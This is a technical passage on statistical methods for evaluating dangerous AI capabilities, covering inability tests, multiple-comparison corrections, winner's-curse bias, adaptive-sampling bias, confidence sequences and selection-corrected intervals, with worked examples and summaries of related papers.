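Under this rule, a lucky success on a task the model rarely completes has a limited effect. If the model succeeds on its first attempt at a task with a 1% success rate, the observed rate is 100% and the evaluator keeps attempting that task. Nine failures in a row then lower the observed rate to 10%, and the provisional answer changes to no. If the model has failed its only attempt at every other task, the evaluator moves on after four more failures, when the evidence against this task becomes stronger than that against the others.

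Jourdan and Réda prove that APGAI detects the absence of good arms more efficiently than equal allocation does. When a good arm exists, equal allocation can have the better guarantee, although in their experiments APGAI did better on most lists and about as well on the others. They explain that the two situations need such different sampling that switching to one mode too early causes errors. They leave open the problem of designing a fixed-budget method with strong guarantees in both situations.

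### Correcting for the number of tasks

The two claims also differ in how an evaluator should account for the number of tasks. If an evaluator tests 20 tasks that each have a success rate of 10%, separate tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of wrongly finding at least one task above the 10% threshold. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to test each of the K tasks at level δ/K, which is 0.25% here. With 20 attempts at a task, the evaluator then needs at least seven successes instead of five to declare its rate above 10%. A task with a true rate of 20% produces at least seven successes only 9% of the time, compared with 37% for at least five.

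An inability claim needs no such correction if the evaluator makes it only when every task passes its own test. If the claim is false, at least one task has a success rate at or above γ, and the evaluator can make the claim only if that task passes. With a test at level δ, this happens with probability at most δ, however many other tasks are on the list. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) gives the same reason, that there is only one opportunity to make the error.

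The exemption covers only the claim about the whole list. An evaluator who reports that 14 of 20 tasks are below the threshold and the other six are uncertain has made 14 separate claims. To keep the chance that any of them is wrong below 5%, the evaluator should return to the 0.25% level. Ruling out a task with no successes then takes 57 attempts instead of 29.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves this asymmetry for product experiments at Spotify. The company releases a change only if at least one success metric improves and no guardrail metric worsens by more than a set margin. The tests for improvement need a correction for the number of metrics, but the guardrail tests do not.

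They also show that requiring a change to pass every guardrail test makes harmless changes more likely to fail, because each test has some chance of not showing that the change is harmless. With ten independent metrics and an 80% chance of passing each test, a harmless change has less than an 11% chance of passing them all. Experiments with many guardrails therefore need larger samples.

The effect is severe for a list of 20 tasks. Suppose that every task has a true success rate of 1%, and the evaluator gives each the same number of attempts and tests it against 10% at the uncorrected 5% level:

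| Attempts per task | Successes allowed | Total attempts | Chance that one task passes | Chance that all 20 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 580 | 74.7% | 0.3% |
| 46 | 1 | 920 | 92.2% | 20% |
| 61 | 2 | 1,220 | 97.7% | 62% |
| 76 | 3 | 1,520 | 99.3% | 86% |
| 89 | 4 | 1,780 | 99.8% | 96% |

If the model never succeeded, 580 attempts would be enough, but they are almost useless here because a single success on any task invalidates the claim. Some statisticians have suggested a less strict significance level for each test, since results like these are common when every test has to pass. For an inability claim, that would increase the risk of declaring a dangerous model safe.

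The stopping rules in Kaufmann and colleagues' paper have the same asymmetry. The evidence needed to declare that no task exceeds the threshold depends on ln(1/δ), while the evidence needed to declare that a task exceeds it depends on ln(K/δ). (They also describe a rule that pools attempts from several promising tasks.) Both requirements are well above the theoretical minimum because the rules must remain valid at every point in the test. If the observed rates matched the true ones, declaring that a 20% task exceeds 10% would take about 490 attempts instead of 60. Ruling out 20 tasks with 1% rates would take about 4,900 instead of 740. The paper's main simulations never produced a wrong answer, which Kaufmann and colleagues take as a sign that the rules are still too cautious.

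### Testing that a dangerous capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this kind of testing to AI safety in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it cannot. They start with a one-sided test of whether a capability's true rate is below a safety threshold, given the number of independent trials and successes. They derive exact tests for small samples, along with power curves, which show how likely a test is to confirm a real absence. For evaluations of several capabilities at once, they provide the Bonferroni correction and the less strict Simes correction.

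Applying these tools to published evaluation data showed that several widely cited findings that a capability was absent were underpowered. The evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a version based on the sequential probability ratio test, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This test compares two possible success rates, such as 10% and 1%, and keeps a running total of the evidence. Each failure adds ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.095, and each success subtracts ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, so one success cancels about 24 failures. When the total reaches ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 for δ = 5%, the evaluator declares that the rate is below 10%. The full test also has a lower limit, at which the evaluator stops and declares the capability present.

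A task passes after 32 straight failures, three more than a fixed test requires. The advantage over a fixed test is that when the model occasionally succeeds, the evaluator can keep going until the total recovers. Without the lower limit, a task with a 1% success rate takes about 43 attempts on average, so 20 such tasks take about 850. This is less than half of the 1,780 in the last row of the table, because only the tasks on which the model happens to succeed need extra attempts. However, the evaluator has to choose the lower rate in advance. When the test compares 10% with 1%, a task with a true rate of 5% has only about an even chance of ever passing.

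Even this more efficient test needs more attempts than the evaluator in the running example has. If all 20 tasks had a success rate of 1%, 400 attempts would rule out only about nine of them.

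## Why the highest observed success rate is a biased estimate

The simplest figure to report after a test is the highest observed success rate on any task. Under equal allocation, this figure is too high on average, because the task with the highest observed rate is likely to be one on which the model was lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

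### Where the excess comes from

Under equal allocation, each task's observed rate p̂_i is correct on average. In any single test, the highest observed rate is at least as high as the observed rate of the most capable task, because that task is on the list too. The average of the highest rate therefore can't be below the true maximum:

E[max p̂_i] ≥ max E[p̂_i] = p*.

Van Hasselt (2013) proves in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the highest observed success rate equals the highest true success rate on average only if the most capable task is certain to have the highest observed rate. Otherwise, a weaker task sometimes scores higher by luck, which raises the average.

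The effect is largest when all tasks have the same true success rate. Suppose 20 tasks each have a true rate of 5% and get 20 attempts, for an expected one success per task. A single task has at most two successes with probability 92.5%. All 20 tasks do so with probability 0.925²⁰, or about 21%, so in about 79% of tests at least one task has three or more. Repeating this calculation for every possible number of successes gives an average of 3.12 successes for the task with the most. The highest observed rate therefore averages 15.6%, about three times the true rate.

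A longer list gives luck more chances. With 100 such tasks, the average top rate would be 20.3%. More attempts reduce the excess, but slowly, since it takes about four times as many per task to halve it. Van Hasselt also quotes a general upper limit on the excess,

√((K − 1)/K × the sum of the variances of the p̂_i),

which is 21 percentage points for the list of 5% tasks, about twice the actual excess of 10.6.

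### Excess, shortfall and the identity that links them

An evaluator may compare the top observed rate with the true rate of the selected task or with the true maximum. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of business experiments, give each comparison its own name. If s is the selected task, the selective winner's curse is p̂_s − p_s, the excess over that task's own true rate. The global winner's curse is p̂_s − p*, the excess over the true maximum. Their third quantity is regret, p* − p_s, which is what the evaluator loses by selecting the wrong task. Subtracting the second from the first gives

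(p̂_s − p_s) − (p̂_s − p*) = p* − p_s,

so the selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. The table gives the averages for the list of equal tasks and for the running example, both with 20 attempts per task:

| | All 20 tasks at 5% | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Top observed rate | 15.6% | 20.8% |
| True maximum | 5% | 20% |
| Selected task's true rate | 5% | 17.1% |
| Selective winner's curse | 10.6 points | 3.7 points |
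| Global winner's curse | 10.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Regret | 0 points | 2.9 points |

When all tasks have equal true success rates, no choice is wrong, so the regret is zero and the two curses are the same. In the running example, the highest observed rate is close to the true maximum, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The evaluator selects a weaker task 19% of the time, which lowers the average true rate of the selected task, but the lucky results that led to those mistakes raise the reported rate back to about 20%. An evaluator who retested the selected task should expect a success rate of 17.1%, not 20.8%.

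Berman and colleagues compared ways of correcting the bias and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected rate did best when one option was much better than the others, and methods that use separate data for selection and estimation did best when the options were nearly equal. The evaluator doesn't know which case applies. Most of their simulations had two options with normally distributed outcomes, but the ranking of methods by bias hardly changed when the outcomes were successes and failures.

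### Why adaptive sampling pulls estimates down

Adaptive allocation adds a bias in the opposite direction. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a rule favours options that have done well so far, each option's observed average is too low on average. The proof also requires that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which other one it picks. Common bandit rules meet this condition. The bias arises because a task that starts luckily gets more attempts, which bring its observed rate back towards the truth, while a task that starts unluckily gets few or no more, so its estimate tends to stay low.

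An example adapted from theirs has two tasks and three attempts. The evaluator attempts each task once and gives the third attempt to the task that did better, tossing a coin if they tied. One task has a true success rate of 20%. If its first attempt succeeds, its observed rate is 100%, and it will probably get the third attempt, which usually fails and cuts the rate to 50%. If its first attempt fails, its observed rate is zero, and it gets the third attempt, which could raise that rate, less than half the time. Over all possible outcomes, its observed rate averages 16%, whatever the other task's true rate is. In general, this rule lowers the average observed rate of a task with true rate p by p(1 − p)/4.

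Now suppose the evaluator reports the higher of the two observed rates. Choosing the higher one pushes the figure up, while the adaptive third attempt pushes it down, and the result depends on the rival:

| Rival's true rate | Average of the higher observed rate | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.6% | 20% |
| 5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 1% | 16.6% | 20% |

A rival task with the same success rate has a fair chance of a lucky success, so the upward bias dominates. A rival with a 1% success rate almost never has one, but it still gets half of the third attempts when the first attempts at both tasks fail, so the downward bias dominates. At 5% the two biases nearly cancel. If each task always got the same number of attempts, all three averages would be above 20%.

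Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, criticise the title of Nie and colleagues' paper as misleading for practitioners. The proof covers an option and a stopping time that are both fixed in advance, but a real search usually chooses what to report, and sometimes when to stop, after seeing results. They give a general formula for a task named in advance. If N_i is the number of attempts at task i, the bias of its observed rate is

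−Cov(p̂_i, N_i) / E[N_i].

The covariance is positive when good results bring more attempts, which biases the rate downward. It is zero under equal allocation because N_i never varies. It is negative when good results end the test early, so stopping at a success biases the rate upward. For example, an evaluator who repeats a task with a 5% success rate until the model first succeeds, then records the rate as one success in N attempts, will report 15.8% on average. This error is about as large as the error from picking the best of 20 such tasks.

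The bias also depends on whether the search selects the task, because a task's observed rate is too high on average in the searches that select it and too low in the searches that don't. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) proved this in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* for a version of sequential halving that ranks the tasks in each round by that round's results alone. They warn that low estimates for discarded options can give "a false sense of comfort". In the running example, the search drops the most capable task in the first round only after four straight failures, so its recorded rate is then 0% instead of 20%.

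### Why no estimator of the true maximum is unbiased

Van Hasselt cites proofs that, for many common distributions, no formula can turn the results into an unbiased estimate of p*. These proofs go back to a 1968 result by Blumenthal and Cohen for two normal means. The obstacle is that the maximum has a kink where two tasks have equal success rates.

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, no estimator of the highest true success rate is unbiased for every set of rates. Suppose there are two tasks, and the second has a true rate of 10%. As the first task's rate rises from zero, the true maximum stays at 10% until the first task's rate passes 10%, and then rises with it. The average value of any estimator is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible results. Each probability is a polynomial in the success rates, so the average is too. To be unbiased, the average would have to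 stay constant while the first task's rate is between 0% and 10%, but a polynomial that is constant over that range is constant everywhere, so it can't rise with the maximum. The argument also covers adaptive tests with a fixed budget, because the rule for choosing tasks depends on the unknown rates only through the results.

The best-known alternative to the top observed rate is the double estimator, which van Hasselt analyses as a form of cross-validation. The evaluator splits each task's attempts into two halves, selects a task using the first half, and takes that task's observed rate from the second. The evaluator then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two rates. Luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so each rate is an unbiased estimate of the selected task's true rate. Since no task has a true rate above p*, the double estimator is never too high on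 average, and it is too low on average whenever the evaluator has some chance of selecting a weaker task.

The evaluator chooses the task less accurately, because each choice now rests on half the attempts. This does no harm for the 20 tasks with equal rates of 5%, where the estimate averages exactly 5%. In the running example, the evaluator identifies the most capable task only 61% of the time with ten attempts per task, compared with 81% with all twenty. The double estimator averages about 13.7%, which is 6.3 points too low, while the uncorrected top rate was only 0.8 points too high. Van Hasselt found the same pattern in simulations of 30 advertisements with click rates from 2% to 5%, where even the least biased variant was further off on average than the highest observed rate.

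Using more of the attempts for selection reduces the downward bias but makes the estimate noisier. Van Hasselt recommends calculating both the top observed rate and a cross-validated one, because both estimates are more likely to be accurate if they agree. The true maximum will often lie between them, but averaging them does not reliably correct the bias, since the size of each bias depends on the unknown rates.

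Bayesian estimates of the maximum have a bias that depends on the prior. In one of van Hasselt's examples, two arms both succeed half the time and each gets two attempts. The higher observed rate averages 65.6%. A Bayesian estimate whose prior treats every success rate as equally likely averages 65.8%, which is slightly worse. That prior is even less suitable for a long list of tasks, because with 20 tasks it implies an expected true maximum of 95% before any attempts.

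### Measured sizes in AI evaluation

Published measurements of the winner's curse in AI evaluation involve choosing among models or prompts rather than tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much leaderboards overstate the top model's score. They repeatedly drew random sets of questions from each benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and recorded how far the top model's score on that set exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the benchmark's full size.

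Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest was for a benchmark with only 50 questions and 81 models. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the correction lowered the two leading entries from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The average error in the top score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

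The errors can be much larger when the test is small and the search is long. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of selection questions. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final score on the selection questions exceeded this held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

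When GEPA, a program that improves prompts, started from an already strong prompt and used 16 questions to select among candidates, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two benchmarks. The real gains were only 1.6 and 4.1 points, and the rest was luck. In Hu and Tang's statistical model, this happens because only a fraction h² of the variance in candidates' measured scores reflects real differences. On average, only that fraction of the top candidate's lead over the others is real.

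Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the loops' reported gains, but a typical estimate was still wrong by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that accounting for selection could also change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

These sizes don't transfer directly to a list of dangerous tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, the luck comes from which questions a benchmark contains, and the corrections treat each model's answers as fixed, whereas on a list of dangerous tasks the luck comes from how repeated attempts at the same task turn out. The models on a leaderboard also answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated, while attempts at different tasks can be independent. A sample of 20 attempts per task is closer in size to Hu and Tang's 16-question loops than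 to a 500-question benchmark.

### False alarms and missed capabilities

An evaluator might declare a dangerous capability whenever the top observed rate reaches the 10% threshold. With 20 tasks that each have a true success rate of 5%, and 20 attempts per task, this rule would raise a false alarm 99.8% of the time, because some task almost always has at least two successes. In the running example, where the true maximum is 20%, the top observed rate reaches 10% in 98.4% of tests. The rule therefore declares a dangerous capability about equally often whether or not the model has one.

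Checking for a false alarm takes fairly little effort. Attempts at the selected task made after the selection give an unbiased estimate of that task's success rate. They provide no information about tasks that the search dropped.

The top observed rate is too high on average, but it still falls below the true maximum in many individual tests, so it is not a safe upper bound. In the running example with equal allocation, it is below the true maximum of 20% in 39% of tests. Adaptive elimination makes large underestimates much more common. Sequential halving drops the most capable task in the first round 22% of the time, and the evaluator then usually selects a task with a true rate of 5% and an observed rate of roughly 6%. When later eliminations are included, the reported rate is below the threshold in nearly a quarter of searches, compared with 1.6% of tests under equal allocation. The reported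 rate averages about 17% over all searches, three percentage points below the true maximum.

Correcting for the winner's curse can make this error worse. A common correction, which Berman and colleagues include in their comparison, moves every task's estimate towards the average of the whole list, especially when the estimates are noisy. They note that this can bias the result downward when one option is far better than the rest, which is the case an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to detect. In the running example, four successes in 20 attempts would become an estimate of about 6% if the spread of true rates were known exactly. A low estimate of the winner is cautious on a leaderboard but dangerous in a safety decision, so the evaluator needs an upper confidence limit that covers every task on the list, including those dropped early.

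## Confidence intervals that remain valid after adaptive selection

After a search, the evaluator wants to report a range for the success rate instead of a single biased figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Here, the true value could be either the selected task's success rate, p_s, or the highest true success rate among all the tasks, p*.

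The selected task's success rate, p_s, is never above the true maximum, p*, so a valid lower limit for p_s is also valid for p*. If the selected task succeeds at least 12% of the time, the maximum is at least 12%. An upper limit for p_s may not be valid for p*. If the selected task's upper limit is 30%, the search could still have dropped a task with a rate of 50%.

### Why the ordinary interval fails

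The ordinary binomial interval assumes the evaluator picked the task before seeing any results. In the earlier example, 20 tasks each have a 5% success rate and get 20 attempts. A task's one-sided 95% lower limit is above its true rate of 5% if it has at least four successes, which happens 1.6% of the time for a task named in advance. But the evaluator reports the task with the most successes, and at least one of the 20 tasks has four or more in 27% of tests, so the reported lower limit is too high 27% of the time instead of at most 5%.

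The upper limit is not a valid bound on the true maximum when the search drops the task with the highest success rate, as sequential halving sometimes does in the running example. If it instead selects a task with a 5% success rate, six successes in 94 attempts would give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 12.2%, below the true maximum of 20%.

### Fresh attempts on the selected task

The simplest remedy is to test the selected task again and ignore the results that led to its selection:

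1. Run the search and select a task by any rule.
2. Choose the number of fresh attempts, m, before making any of them.
3. Make all m attempts under fixed conditions and count the successes, x.
4. Calculate an ordinary interval from the fresh attempts alone. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which x or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would.

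The method assumes that the fresh attempts are independent of the search and of one another. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that with independent data, an analyst can treat the selected target as if it had been fixed in advance. The interval is then valid whichever task the search selects, and also on average over all searches.

Setting aside fresh attempts to estimate the selected task's success rate leaves fewer for the search. If that rate is 20%, 50 fresh attempts have a 56% chance of putting the one-sided 95% lower limit above the 10% threshold. The chance rises to 87% with 100 attempts and 96% with 150. An evaluator with 400 attempts would therefore need to set aside about a quarter of them for an 87% chance.

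Step 2 matters because an evaluator who adds more attempts after a disappointing result gives the task another chance to pass. An evaluator who wants to decide when to stop along the way needs a different kind of interval.

### Betting against a success rate

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis is true, its average value is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes it as a gambler's capital in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

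Suppose the hypothesis is that a task has a 10% success rate, and the gambler suspects that the rate is 20%. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on every attempt. A success doubles the capital, because it is twice as likely at a rate of 20%, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. A result known as Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital in such a game ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The evaluator can therefore watch the capital after every attempt and reject the hypothesis if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection.

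Three successes in the first five attempts would raise the capital to 2³ × (8/9)², or $6.32, which is not enough. Twenty successes in 100 attempts would raise it to about $85. The test also works for true rates below 10%, because the gambler then loses money on average.

In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's general version, the gambler multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(x − m)

after each attempt, where m is the rate under test, x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. In the example, λ is 10/9. The gambler may change λ in the light of earlier results, but must choose it before seeing the next one. The result x can also be a score between 0 and 1, so the method works for partial credit. An evaluator can also bet on failures to collect evidence that a rate is below a threshold, which is useful in audits of inability claims.

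### From bets to a confidence sequence

To get an interval, the evaluator plays a separate game against every possible success rate and keeps the rates against which the capital has stayed below 1/α. In the game against the true rate, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true rate, however long the test continues. This series of intervals is called a confidence sequence.

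The gambler usually doesn't know which alternative to bet on. One solution is to divide the initial dollar evenly among bets aimed at every rate from 0% to 100%. After s successes in n attempts, the capital in the game against rate m is then

1 / ((n + 1) × P(s)),

where P(s) is the binomial probability of exactly s successes in n attempts at rate m. The interval contains every m for which this is below 1/α.

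Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop confidence intervals that remain valid under any stopping rule, including intervals for success-or-failure data. In one comparison, their intervals were less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a huge range of sample sizes.

Their simplest formula is less suitable for rare successes. For results between 0 and 1, it gives an interval that extends

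0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / n)

on both sides of the observed rate. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it takes no account of the lower noise at low success rates. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a simple formula is essential.

To cover a search over K tasks, the evaluator gives each task its own confidence sequence with error probability α/K. These error probabilities sum to α, so all K sequences hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The intervals are therefore valid for any allocation rule, stopping rule or way of selecting a task. The only requirement is that each attempt at a task has the same chance of success whatever happened earlier.

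These intervals also give a confidence interval for the true maximum, which runs from the highest of the K lower limits to the highest of the K upper limits.

### Both methods on one data set

Suppose the evaluator in the running example gives each of the 20 tasks 10 attempts, drops 15 tasks, and gives the 5 finalists 20 more attempts each. The search selects a finalist with 7 successes in 30 attempts. The evaluator had already decided to spend the remaining 100 attempts on whichever task was selected, and 20 of them succeed.

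The simultaneous confidence sequences use all 400 attempts. With 20 tasks, each has an error probability of 0.25%, so a game has to reach $400 to exclude a rate:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Successes per task | Interval for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected task | 130 | 27 | 8.9% to 37.4% |
| Four other finalists | 30 | 2 | 0.04% to 38.5% |
| Fifteen dropped tasks | 10 | 0 | 0% to 56.8% |

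The simple formula from Howard and colleagues would give the selected task an interval from about 0% to 41.5%.

The next table compares these results with intervals from the 100 fresh attempts alone. The second row uses a confidence sequence for the fresh attempts, which would have let the evaluator stop at any time.

| Method | Selected task's rate | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts, number fixed in advance | 12.7% to 29.2% | at least 12.7% |
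| Fresh attempts, free to stop at any time | 9.3% to 34.8% | at least 9.3% |
| Simultaneous confidence sequences | 8.9% to 37.4% | 8.9% to 56.8% |

Only the interval from the fixed number of fresh attempts lies entirely above the 10% threshold. It is also the narrowest, even though it ignores three quarters of the data. However, the simultaneous sequences are the only method here that gives an upper limit for the true maximum. That limit is high because ten failures in a row are weak evidence that a dropped task has a low success rate. This search would drop the most capable task in the first round about one time in ten.

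An evaluator who wants only an upper limit for the maximum can use the full 5% for each task, for the same reason that an inability claim about the whole list needs no correction. The upper limit then falls from 56.8% to 41.7%.

The choice of bets can also change the conclusion. Dividing the initial dollar evenly covers every alternative, but it is weaker than a bet on the right one. Suppose the evaluator had decided before the search to test every task with the earlier bet of 20% against 10%. With 27 successes in 130 attempts, the capital for the selected task would be about $723. This exceeds the $400 needed for 20 tasks, so the evaluator could conclude that the task's rate is above 10% without relying on the fresh attempts alone. The evaluator can't choose the bet after seeing the results, and this bet would work less well for a task with a true rate of 12%.

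### A lower limit that pools several tasks

When a model succeeds at several tasks at about the same rate, each task may have too few attempts to show that its rate is above the threshold. Pooling the attempts can still show that at least one task exceeds it. If every task in a group has a true rate of at most 10%, the group's pooled rate should not be far above 10%, however the evaluator divides the attempts.

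Kaufmann and colleagues turned this idea into a lower limit for the maximum. For a group S with N_S attempts and a pooled observed rate p̂_S, the evaluator rules out a maximum of q, for any q below p̂_S, if

N_S × d(p̂_S, q) ≥ 3 ln(1 + ln N_S) + T.

Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier. The threshold T depends on the permitted error and on a weight that the evaluator assigned to the group before testing. The weights of all possible groups add up to 1, which accounts for the evaluator's freedom to choose a group after seeing the results. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend giving the same total weight to each group size. The evaluator can rank the tasks by observed rate and check only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, instead of every possible group.

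Suppose four of 20 tasks have a 20% success rate and the observed rates match the true ones. With an error probability of 5%, the pooled rule needs about 720 attempts, or 180 at each of the four tasks, to show that the maximum success rate is above 10%. A rule that evaluates each task separately needs about 490 attempts at one of the four, or 1,960 in total if the evaluator tests all four equally. In a simulation with ten arms, the pooled rule also stopped earlier on average than one that evaluated each arm separately.

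Pooling doesn't help when the model is capable at only one task. In the running example, making the same number of attempts at each of the five tasks, one with a 20% success rate and four with 5%, would give an average success rate of 8%, which is below the threshold. Pooling also can't lower the upper limit for the maximum, because weak results on some tasks don't rule out a high rate on another.

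### Intervals that correct for selection

Other methods reuse the search data and correct for the selection. One approach considers only hypothetical tests in which the same task would have been selected. Its interval contains the true rates that make the observed result plausible among those tests. These intervals can be extremely wide when several tasks have similar rates.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid interval reduces this problem by using part of the error probability for simultaneous intervals for all the tasks. According to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), the method then corrects for both the selection and the assumption that the simultaneous interval contains the selected task's true rate. It requires normally distributed estimates whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated.

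Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, works with other distributions and with correlated errors. It has three steps:

1. For any assumed set of true rates, let each task's observed rate stray from its true rate by r or by half the task's gap, whichever is larger.
2. Choose the smallest r for which the chance that any task strays further is at most α.
3. Keep every rate for the selected task that belongs to some assumed set compatible with all the results.

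Tasks far behind the leader have wide allowances, so they account for very little of the error probability. For 20 tasks with equal, normally distributed errors, r ranges from about 3.0 standard errors when all the tasks are tied to 1.96 when one is far ahead, which is the usual value for a task chosen in advance. The method has no settings to tune, and the interval is also valid for the true maximum.

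Both methods suit equal allocation, although normal approximations are poor for a task with one success in 20 attempts. Neither can be applied directly to an adaptive search. The hybrid interval requires estimates that are approximately normal and centred on the true success rates, but adaptive sampling biases them downward. If a task is dropped after four failures, its observed success rate and estimated standard error are both zero.

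The zoom correction is easier to repair, because its proof requires only a limit on how often observed rates differ greatly from the true rates. The usual limit assumes a fixed number of attempts. An evaluator could replace it with one that holds for any number of attempts, but the intervals would be wider, as with confidence sequences. A task with very few attempts would also need its own wide allowance.

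Perry and colleagues give another reason to prefer separate data where possible. Many corrections centre the interval on the biased observed rate and widen it equally on both sides. In a simulation that selected the highest of 100 normal variables after adding random noise, even the narrowest such interval with the required coverage was wider on average than the interval from another method. That method used the noise to separate the information needed for selection from the information left for the interval.

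### Weighting by selection probabilities

If the evaluator chooses tasks at random with known probabilities, weighting can correct the bias caused by adaptive sampling. Let e_t be the probability, given the results so far, that the rule chooses a particular task for attempt t. In a test with T attempts, the inverse-probability estimate of that task's success rate is

(1/T) × the sum of 1/e_t over all successful attempts at the task.

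The estimate gives a success more weight when the allocation rule was unlikely to choose that task. This compensates for the attempts a task misses after an unlucky start, so the estimate is correct on average.

The estimate can also be very unstable. Suppose the evaluator uses 20% of attempts on tasks chosen at random from the 20, so every task has at least a 1% chance of selection on each attempt. In a test with 400 attempts, one success on a task that had a 1% chance of selection adds 100/400, or 25 percentage points, to that task's estimated success rate.

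Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show that this instability can also invalidate the usual interval. In their example, two arms have identical normally distributed rewards. The experimenter splits the first half of the test equally between them, then gives the apparent leader 90% of the second half. Even with a million observations, the ordinary average is biased downward. The inverse-probability estimate is unbiased, but it doesn't follow a normal distribution, because it is more precise when the arm does well by chance in the first half and so gets more observations later.

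Their solution is to give each observation a second weight that stabilizes the variance. In the simplest case, this weight is e_t, which cancels the division by e_t. The estimate is then the number of successes divided by the sum of the task's selection probabilities. To reduce noise, they also subtract a prediction based on earlier results. With suitable weights, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, and the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

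Sequential halving, LUCB and Track-and-Stop don't meet the requirements, because at each step they give most tasks no chance of selection. Top-two Thompson sampling gives every task some chance, but the evaluator may have to estimate that chance by simulation before each attempt. The proof also requires the effective number of observations to grow without limit, which poorly describes a task with 15 attempts and no successes. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021), which extends the approach to rules that use background information about each case, includes similar warnings about finite samples and multiple comparisons.

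Weighting also doesn't correct for selecting a task at the end, because the guarantee is for a task named in advance. Hadad and colleagues suggest using their estimates as input to methods such as the one by Andrews and colleagues. This would deal with both problems in a large test, but 400 attempts across 20 tasks are probably too few.

### SIREN

Two tools from 2026 apply these ideas to language models. SIREN, by Zhang and colleagues, is for developers who have tried many prompts and kept a shortlist. It fixes the shortlist and randomly splits a separate set of questions in half. It uses scores on one half to give better prompts more weight, then calculates the prompts' weighted average score on the other half. SIREN repeats this ten times with different splits and averages the results. It then calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions, without repeating the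 search for prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight models and two ways of searching for prompts. Across the four combinations of subject and search method, the highest observed score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value was the expected score under SIREN's own weighting rule. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN.

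In controlled simulations, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. When the method instead put all the weight on the top prompt in each split, coverage fell to 89.8% for nearly tied prompts.

The weighting that makes these intervals reliable also makes SIREN unsuitable for estimating a maximum. With the settings in the main experiments, a prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1. If an evaluator applied this rule to the tasks in the running example, the 20% task would get a weight of 5.9%, compared with 5% under equal weighting. Even with perfectly known rates, the weighted average would be 2.9%, close to the plain average of 2.75% and far below the true maximum of 20%. A sharper rule would give the best task more weight but would bring back the problem with near ties. The intervals are also conditional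 on the shortlist, so they can't account for a capable task that the search dropped.

### CELEUS

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to estimate a model's average error rate on a large set of questions. A smaller model first helps predict which answers are wrong. CELEUS then checks the questions likely to be most informative, corrects the predictions by inverse-probability weighting, and updates a confidence sequence after each check. Each remaining question's chance of being checked is at least 40% of what it would be under uniform sampling, which prevents the weights from becoming extreme.

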